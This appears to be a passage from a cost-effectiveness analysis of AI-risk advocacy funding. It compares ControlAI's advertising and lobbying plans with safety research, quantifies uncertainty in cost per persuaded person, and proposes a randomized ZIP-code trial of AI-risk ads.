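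The plan could still be a good use of money even if its estimated chance of success is far too high. At $50 million a year for three years, a 0.125% chance of a complete ban would match the $1.2 million benchmark for research. The larger budget has less room for error. At $500 million a year for three years, a 3% chance of success works out to $500,000 per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, which still beats research, but a 0.3% chance works out to $5 million, which doesn't. Whether to fund the larger version therefore depends on the skeptic's question of whether the chance is 30%, 3% or 0.3%.

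None of this shows how much advertising contributes, since ControlAI would spend only about a third of the smaller budget on ads. If most of the effect came from the briefings, the same 10% could be an argument for cutting the ads.

### How fast each use can absorb money

Lobbying looks cheap per meeting, but Congress has only 535 voting members. ControlAI would need 18 staff to brief them all, and with ten times the budget it would only double or triple its American policy team. Another $5 million a year would pay for at least one person in each of many other countries, including almost all of the G20. After that, more money would mostly pay for higher salaries, better-connected staff and repeat visits.

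Research can absorb more money, but the number of people limits how fast it can grow. A September 2025 count found about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety. According to The Counterfactual, only about 30 to 60 people decide which projects get grants. At Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, three of these grantmakers gave out $140 million in a year, or about $47 million each.

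That shortage may be easier to fix than it sounds. A grantmaker there wrote that his team tripled in size in a year and gave out about three times as much money, with no drop in the value of its typical grant. If the field can keep hiring people who choose grants well, advocates of media spending overstate the case that research can't absorb billions, though absorbing that much may still take several years.

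Advertisers can spend almost any sum at once (Coca-Cola spent $5.15 billion in 2024), but the spending may achieve little. According to the newsletter The Counterfactual, a well-reviewed documentary about AI risk by an Oscar-winning director took $713,480 at American cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets, because of poor distribution. The newsletter compares it with *The Social Dilemma*, which reached 100 million households through Netflix. It also cites *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that Ronald Reagan said had changed his thinking. The viewer who mattered most in that case was the president, so the example supports reaching political leaders more than reaching a mass audience.

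A donor with a few million dollars can ignore most of these limits and start with briefings. Because a donor with a billion dollars would run into them, that donor should compare advertising with the last and least useful lobbyist or grant they would fund, not the average one.

### Whether public pressure and lobbying need each other

Advocates of advertising often say that lobbyists fail without voters' support, and that voters achieve nothing unless someone turns their concern into a bill. If both claims are true, the cost-effectiveness of advertising depends on whether lobbying is also funded, and vice versa. Suppose briefings or ads alone would raise the chance of a good law by 1 percentage point, and the two together would raise it by 5. A donor who funds ads would then add 4 points if someone else had already paid for the briefings, but only 1 point if no one had.

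In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a public warning about the danger of AI, which became an accidental test of what attention can do without much else. Within days, dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI, but there was little sign Congress would pass any, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The proposals ranged from company audits and a required "kill switch" to a permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned to introduce, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

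ControlAI argues that a lack of awareness is the main obstacle. Here lawmakers became much more aware almost overnight, at no cost to any donor, and no law followed before the election. That counts against the idea that awareness is enough, but the House had only four working days left to act before the campaign. The new awareness could still have a delayed effect. House Democrats were considering a special committee on AI if they won the chamber, and Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress.

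The episode also suggests that funders could pay for preparation, which falls between advertising and lobbying. A group that has already drafted bills and built relationships can act when a resignation or an accident suddenly makes lawmakers interested. Such preparation costs much less than trying to create that moment with ads.

### Whether publicity could speed up the race

All the comparisons so far assume that awareness of the danger reduces it. Critics of ControlAI's plan think awareness could increase the danger. They point out that Elon Musk's worry about AI helped lead to OpenAI's founding, and that Anthropic also grew out of concern about the risks. Both companies then sped up AI development. The critics say that if governments come to believe AI could be powerful enough to end humanity, they will want to have it before their rivals do.

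Miotti and colleagues answer that the founders of these companies were entrepreneurs and researchers who acted as such people normally do, whereas democratic governments should be more cautious because they spread decisions over many people. They also argue that warning leaders about extinction is different from telling them about power, because the warning is that superintelligence would escape their control and probably kill them too. Another supporter of the plan added that powerful people have already heard how capable AI might become, so further publicity can do only limited harm.

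Critics replied that politicians seek power, which AI offers them. Events in Washington give this some support. When the alarm reached Congress in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if lawmakers rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China," according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. WLRN reported that President Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a hoax. Neither man said the warnings had made him build AI faster, and both already saw AI as a contest. But their reactions undermine Miotti and colleagues' claim that the issue has no real opponents because nobody wants to die. People who don't want extinction can still be opponents if they doubt it will happen or think losing to China is more likely.

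The objection applies more to lobbying than to advertising. The critic who made it most forcefully wanted a mass movement strong enough to overrule political leaders, and thought it was a mistake to inform the leaders first. On that view, a donor should prefer ads for the public to private briefings, even though the briefings cost less per lawmaker. ControlAI answers that only governments can sign a treaty, so someone has to inform them eventually.

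Some people in the field believe that past safety research also backfired, because it made AI models easier to control and therefore easier to sell, which brought in more money and sped up development. A donor who counts a possible backfire against advertising but not against research is comparing them unfairly.

The size of the correction depends on how likely the harm is. If a campaign has a 25% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, its expected benefit falls by half (0.75 − 0.25). In the $36 example, the required rise in the chance of a ban then doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. At a 40% chance of harm, the expected benefit falls by four fifths, and at 50% it falls to zero, whatever the cost per persuaded person.

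## How wide the error range is and what would narrow it

With round-number inputs, the cost per person still persuaded after a month ranged from $1.20 in the favorable case to $1,150 in the unfavorable one, a nearly thousandfold difference. The true cost probably lies in a much narrower, though still wide, range. If the price, the persuasion effect and the survival share are independent, and each has a 5% chance of being at its bad end or worse, all three will be that bad only about once in 8,000 times.

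### Combining three uncertain numbers

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the CPM is between $3 and $23, that the effect is between 0.2 and 5 percentage points, and that between 10% and 50% of the effect remains after a month. Each true value has a 5% chance of being below its range and a 5% chance of being above it. Suppose also that each quantity is lognormal, so it is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. This distribution suits positive quantities whose estimates could easily be several times too high or too low.

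The middle value (the median) of such a quantity is the square root of its low end times its high end. That gives a CPM of $8.31, an effect of 1 point and a survival share of 22.4%. With ten exposures per person:

> median cost = (10 × $8.31 / 1,000) / (0.01 × 0.224) = $37

To find the range around $37, the analyst uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of the high end divided by the low end measures how wide each range is. Simply adding the three widths would give the thousandfold gap again. But independent errors partly cancel, since an unexpectedly high price may come with an unexpectedly strong effect. The correct method is to square the widths, add the squares and take the square root:

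> combined width = √(2.04² + 3.22² + 1.61²) = 4.14

A width of 4.14 on the logarithmic scale means the top of the range is about 60 times the bottom, so the 90% range for the cost is about $5 to $290.

| Input | 90% range | Width (logarithm) | Width squared | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | $3 to $23 | 2.04 | 4.1 | 24% |
| Persuasion effect | 0.2 to 5 points | 3.22 | 10.4 | 61% |
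| Survival share | 10% to 50% | 1.61 | 2.6 | 15% |

The last column shows where better information would help most. A perfect experiment measuring the effect would shrink the range from 60-fold to about 13-fold, while a perfect price quote alone would shrink it only to about 37-fold.

The field evidence suggests lower ranges for two inputs, 0.1 to 2 points for the effect and 5% to 50% for the survival share. With these ranges, the median rises to about $117 and the 90% range runs from about $14 to $1,000.

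These ranges assume that the inputs are independent, which they may not be. An ad that holds people's attention could persuade more of them and for longer. If the logarithms of the effect and the survival share had a correlation of 0.5, the first range would widen from 60-fold to about 110-fold. The correlation could also be negative, since ads in the 2006 midterm races had larger immediate effects than presidential ads, but those effects faded faster. A correlation of −0.5 would narrow the first range to about 30-fold.

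### When the effect may be zero or negative

The effect of an ad can be zero or negative, which a lognormal distribution doesn't allow. The best estimate from the Florida experiment on digital ads was slightly below zero. If there is any chance that an ad persuades nobody, the cost per persuaded person could be infinite and its average is undefined. A negative effect gives a negative cost, so a spreadsheet that ranks options from cheapest to most expensive would put a harmful campaign ahead of effective ones.

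The cost per persuaded person has no sensible average if an ad might persuade no one or backfire, but the number of people persuaded per $1,000 does. Suppose it costs $0.09 to reach someone and a quarter of the ad's effect lasts. The ad has a 70% chance of persuading 1% of the people it reaches, a 20% chance of having no effect and a 10% chance of turning 0.5% of them away. The cost per persuaded person in these three cases is $36, infinite or −$72. The number of people persuaded per $1,000 is 28, 0 or −14, and the average weighted by probability is 18. A donor who wants a price can divide $1,000 by 18 to get about $55 per expected person persuaded.

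The choice of average matters even when the effect is certainly positive. In the lognormal example, the average cost per person is $82, because a few very expensive outcomes raise it. Averaging the number of people persuaded per $1,000 instead gives 59, or $17 per person, because a few very productive outcomes raise that average. The second figure suits a donor who cares about the expected number of people persuaded, but most campaigns would do worse than $17 per person.

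A campaign can also improve one outcome and worsen another. Cao and Athey (2024) ran a field experiment with 14,000 registered American voters in the two weeks before a midterm election. The treatment raised trust in the election by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, mostly among moderate Republicans. They suggest that reassured moderates felt less need to vote. An ad about AI extinction might similarly convince people of the danger but leave them too hopeless to write to a lawmaker. If researchers surveyed only people's concern, they would count that ad as a success.

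### Errors that push estimates in one direction

The calculation so far assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. But some errors mostly make a campaign look better than it is, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct them.

If journals and campaigns mostly report successes, this selective publication will make the average published effect too high. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, which pooled a group of coordinated trials, found no overall effect from giving voters nonpartisan information. The researchers had committed to their analysis in advance, and they remark that others too rarely publish such null results.

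Small studies can greatly overstate small effects when their results are statistically significant. The registered trial *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* plans for 250 people in each main group. If a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, the measured difference between two groups of that size must be at least 8.8 percentage points to be significant. If the true effect were 1 point, any significant positive result would be at least 8.8 times too large. Registration helps because others can see that the trial took place even if it finds no effect.

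Choosing the best-looking option has a similar effect. Suppose a campaign tests ten ads on 5,000 people each, against a control group whose error is small enough to ignore. The ads' true effects average 1 point and typically differ from that by half a point, which is about the relative variation found among real campaign ads. Chance typically shifts each test result by about 0.7 points. On average, the winner will appear to have an effect of about 2.3 points, but its true effect will be about 1.4, which is still better than a randomly chosen ad's. A donor who budgets with the winning score will therefore expect to pay about 40% less per persuaded person than the campaign will cost. Testing the winner again on new people and using only the second result corrects this.

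A donor can make the same mistake when choosing among organizations. The charity with the lowest estimated cost per person is probably good, but lucky data or generous assumptions probably also lowered its estimate.

Another error is to use an average cost to decide whether to spend more. Suppose impressions cost $9 per thousand, and ten exposures persuade 1% of people while twenty persuade 1.2%. Before any of the effect fades, the average cost per persuaded person is $9 with ten exposures and $15 with twenty. But the second ten exposures persuade just another 0.2% of people, so each additional persuaded person costs $45, three times the $15 average.

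Many of the estimates come from organizations that need money. ControlAI's plan includes an estimate, based mostly on gut feeling, of a 10% chance of a ban, and ends with a request for major donors to get in touch. lgonza and a coauthor wrote *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which is more independent, but they belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. They disclose this and invite criticism. They compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns and found that it had recruited lawmakers unusually fast, with about three staff collecting 125 signatures in 16 months. The other campaigns were all fairly successful, so the comparison doesn't exaggerate ControlAI's speed. But it can't show how often campaigns collect signatures and then fail to change the law, so it only weakly supports the conclusion that ControlAI is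 among the most cost-effective options available.

The two accounts of ControlAI's American work also imply different costs. Miotti and colleagues report that meeting 18 members of Congress took five months, which implies about $4,600 per member. The assessment by lgonza gives nine months and 1.2 staff for the same 18, which implies $10,000 per member. The later account may use an old count, but a donor can't tell from the published figures.

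### Why large trials can tell an advertiser so little

Companies that sell products have better data than any AI risk campaign but still struggle to measure what their ads achieve. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analyzed 25 randomized experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. The ads cost $2.8 million in total, and the typical campaign reached more than a million people. The companies could link each person's ads to that person's purchases or new accounts.

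Ads are so cheap that even a tiny effect can pay for them, and tiny effects are hard to measure. In Lewis and Rao's representative campaign, ads cost $0.14 per person. With a profit margin of 50%, the company needed only $0.35 in extra sales per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales were $7 per person, but most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation was $75. Detecting a 35-cent difference in such data takes a very large sample. With 2 million people split evenly between two groups, the company would probably detect that the ads had some effect. With 200,000 people, it would miss the effect 74% of the time.

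A company wants to know whether its ads earned back their cost, which is harder to measure than whether they had any effect. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably tell a 50% return from breaking even, and the typical experiment would have needed nine times as many people to do so. To tell a 10% return from breaking even, the typical retailer would have needed 61 times as many. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the typical confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a company couldn't tell whether a campaign had lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

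Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't does not solve the problem, because advertisers target likely buyers, who would have bought more anyway. Lewis and Rao cite a data company's president who used this method and reported a 300% improvement among viewers. They find this implausible, because it would mean that ads were worth at least ten times their price. Similarly, people who choose to watch a video about AI risk are more likely than others to be concerned about it even without the video.

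Yes-or-no opinions vary much less than purchases, which gives a donor an advantage over these companies. If half of people agree with a statement, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, equal to the average, whereas the standard deviation of sales was usually about ten times the average. But a campaign has to pay for every opinion it measures, while a retailer already has the sales records of a million customers.

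### How many people a test needs

Researchers plan the size of a trial by choosing two error rates. A 5% significance level means that if the ad does nothing, the trial will wrongly report an effect 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the ad has the effect the researchers are looking for, the trial will detect it 80% of the time. When about half of people already agree, the number needed in each group is roughly:

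> people per group = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer at a 50% baseline (0.5 × 0.5), and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. To detect an effect of 1 point, or 0.01, a study needs about 39,000 people per group. Detecting half a point requires four times as many, about 157,000, because the formula squares the effect. Distinguishing a 1-point effect from a half-point effect also requires about 157,000 per group, and the half-point effect would double the cost per persuaded person.

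A trial needs many more people when some of the treatment group doesn't see the ad. If an ad moves the people who see it by 1 point but only half of the treatment group sees it, the groups differ by half a point, and the trial again needs 157,000 people per group. If only a fifth see it, the trial needs about 980,000 per group. Some of Lewis and Rao's experiments reduced this problem by showing the control group an unrelated ad in the same slots. Researchers can then compare only the people who saw one ad or the other. With half of each group exposed, they need about 78,000 people per group instead of 157,000.

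A baseline survey reduces the number of people a trial needs. Most of the variation in opinion between people existed before the ad, and researchers can subtract much of it if they asked everyone the same question beforehand. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, the trial needs 51% as many people (1 − 0.7²). In the Florida experiment, Coppock and colleagues used past election results as their baseline, which cut the standard error from at least 2.25 points to 0.85. Without those results, they would have needed about seven times as many ZIP codes for the same precision.

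| Effect in the whole treatment group | People per group, no baseline survey | With a baseline survey (correlation 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 2 million |

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps further, because a person's answers vary randomly from day to day. Using a baseline survey and the average of two later surveys would lower the number of people needed to detect a 1-point effect from 20,000 to about 14,000 per group. The average would not show whether the effect faded between the two later surveys, so researchers should also report each one separately.

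A null result is useful only if the trial was large enough. When Aggarwal and colleagues found no average effect on turnout among 2 million voters, they could rule out even a change of a third of a point. A more recent trial is harder to interpret. During the 2024 election, researchers randomly assigned half of about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston, Texas, who were likely to distrust elections, to receive videos, text messages, television spots, display ads and postcards about election safeguards. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, most measures of trust didn't rise, although similar messages had produced large gains in survey experiments. But the researchers measured trust among only about 6,400 people. With half of them in each group and no baseline survey, a sample that size can reliably detect only effects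 of 3.5 points or more. The result is evidence against large gains, but a gain of 1 or 2 points remains possible and could make an AI risk campaign worthwhile.

### A regional trial of AI risk ads

A trial of AI risk ads could combine the Florida design with repeated surveys. Independent researchers would choose 1,000 ZIP codes, pair those with similar populations and voting records, and flip a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the ads. Over six weeks, the campaign would show the ads about 22 times to each adult in the 500 selected ZIP codes, at a cost of $0.20 per person.

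The campaign should first choose its ad with cheaper randomized survey tests, and test the winner twice. Focus groups can suggest candidates, such as the account of the Hugging Face attack that worked well for Engagious, but they are less useful for predicting how an ad will do against opposition. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy, but the AI industry might write a better script.

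A polling firm would survey residents of all 1,000 ZIP codes before the ads start, in their final week, and one month and six months after they end. The surveys would ask about AI among many other subjects, so that respondents wouldn't guess the purpose or start paying unusual attention to the ads. Everyone in a ZIP code with ads would count as treated, whether or not they saw one, so the result could be used in the cost formula without adjustment.

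With a baseline survey, detecting a 1-point effect takes 20,000 people per group. But neighbors tend to resemble each other, so each additional person from the same ZIP code adds less information. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people surveyed per ZIP code and r is how alike they are. With 50 people per ZIP code and an assumed r of 0.005, the requirement rises to about 25,000 per group.

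Some people will stop answering, so if 67,000 take the first survey, perhaps 50,000 would answer in the final week of the ads, 45,000 a month later and 35,000 at six months, or about 197,000 interviews in all. Cao and Athey's $100,000 grant was about $7 per voter in their experiment. At that price per interview, the surveys would cost about $1.4 million. Finding 67 willing people in each ZIP code may be much harder than filling a national panel, and at $20 per interview the surveys would cost $3.9 million. If the average ZIP code has 8,000 adults, the ads would add $800,000, though a campaign that already planned to advertise would have spent that money anyway.

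### What the trial could settle

The trial would have a standard error of about 0.36 points in the final week of the ads, which is small enough to show whether ads about AI risk persuade people at a rate closer to that of ballot-measure ads (1.9 points, or about $11 per person before fading) or general-election ads (0.13 points, or about $154). If the trial found a 2-point effect, the 90% range for the effect would be 1.4 to 2.6 points, and the invoices would show how much the ads cost. Only the share of the effect that lasts would still be very uncertain, so the 60-fold range for the cost per persuaded person would shrink to about sixfold.

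The follow-up surveys could measure persistence only if the ads worked well. If a 2-point effect fell by half in a month, the trial would probably detect the remaining 1 point. But in the adjusted central case, only about 0.1 points remain after a month, which a trial of this size can't distinguish from zero. A result of exactly zero at one month would rule out effects above about 0.7 points, so the campaign could conclude only that each lasting convert costs at least $27. By six months, fewer people would still be answering, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 points or more.

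ControlAI could also measure political action at little extra cost. Its website helps people write to their lawmakers, so ControlAI presumably knows roughly where they live. Researchers could compare the number of messages from ZIP codes with and without ads, and keep counting for months without interviewing anyone. This would show whether the ads led to pressure on lawmakers, though not whether the people who wrote had changed their minds.

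At $1.4 million, the surveys would cost about 9% of the $16 million that ControlAI proposes to spend on ads each year, or 17% of the $8 million campaign that Combs described. Suppose a donor with $16 million for ads thinks costs of $11 and $154 per persuaded person are equally likely. If the ads work well, paying for the surveys means persuading about 127,000 fewer people. If they work badly, the donor finds out in time to spend about $13.8 million on something else. On these assumptions, the trial is worth its cost if the donor's next-best option is at least as good as persuading people for about $60 each. The donor would have to act on the results from the final week of the ads, because the field moves fast and the findings could be out of date after a six-month wait.

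A group with $500,000 to spend can't justify a trial of this size, but several groups could run smaller ones with the same survey questions and agree in advance to publish every result. Coppock and colleagues calculated that their Florida experiment alone had a 21% chance of detecting a 1-point effect. Combining it with the three earlier experiments raised the chance to 89%.
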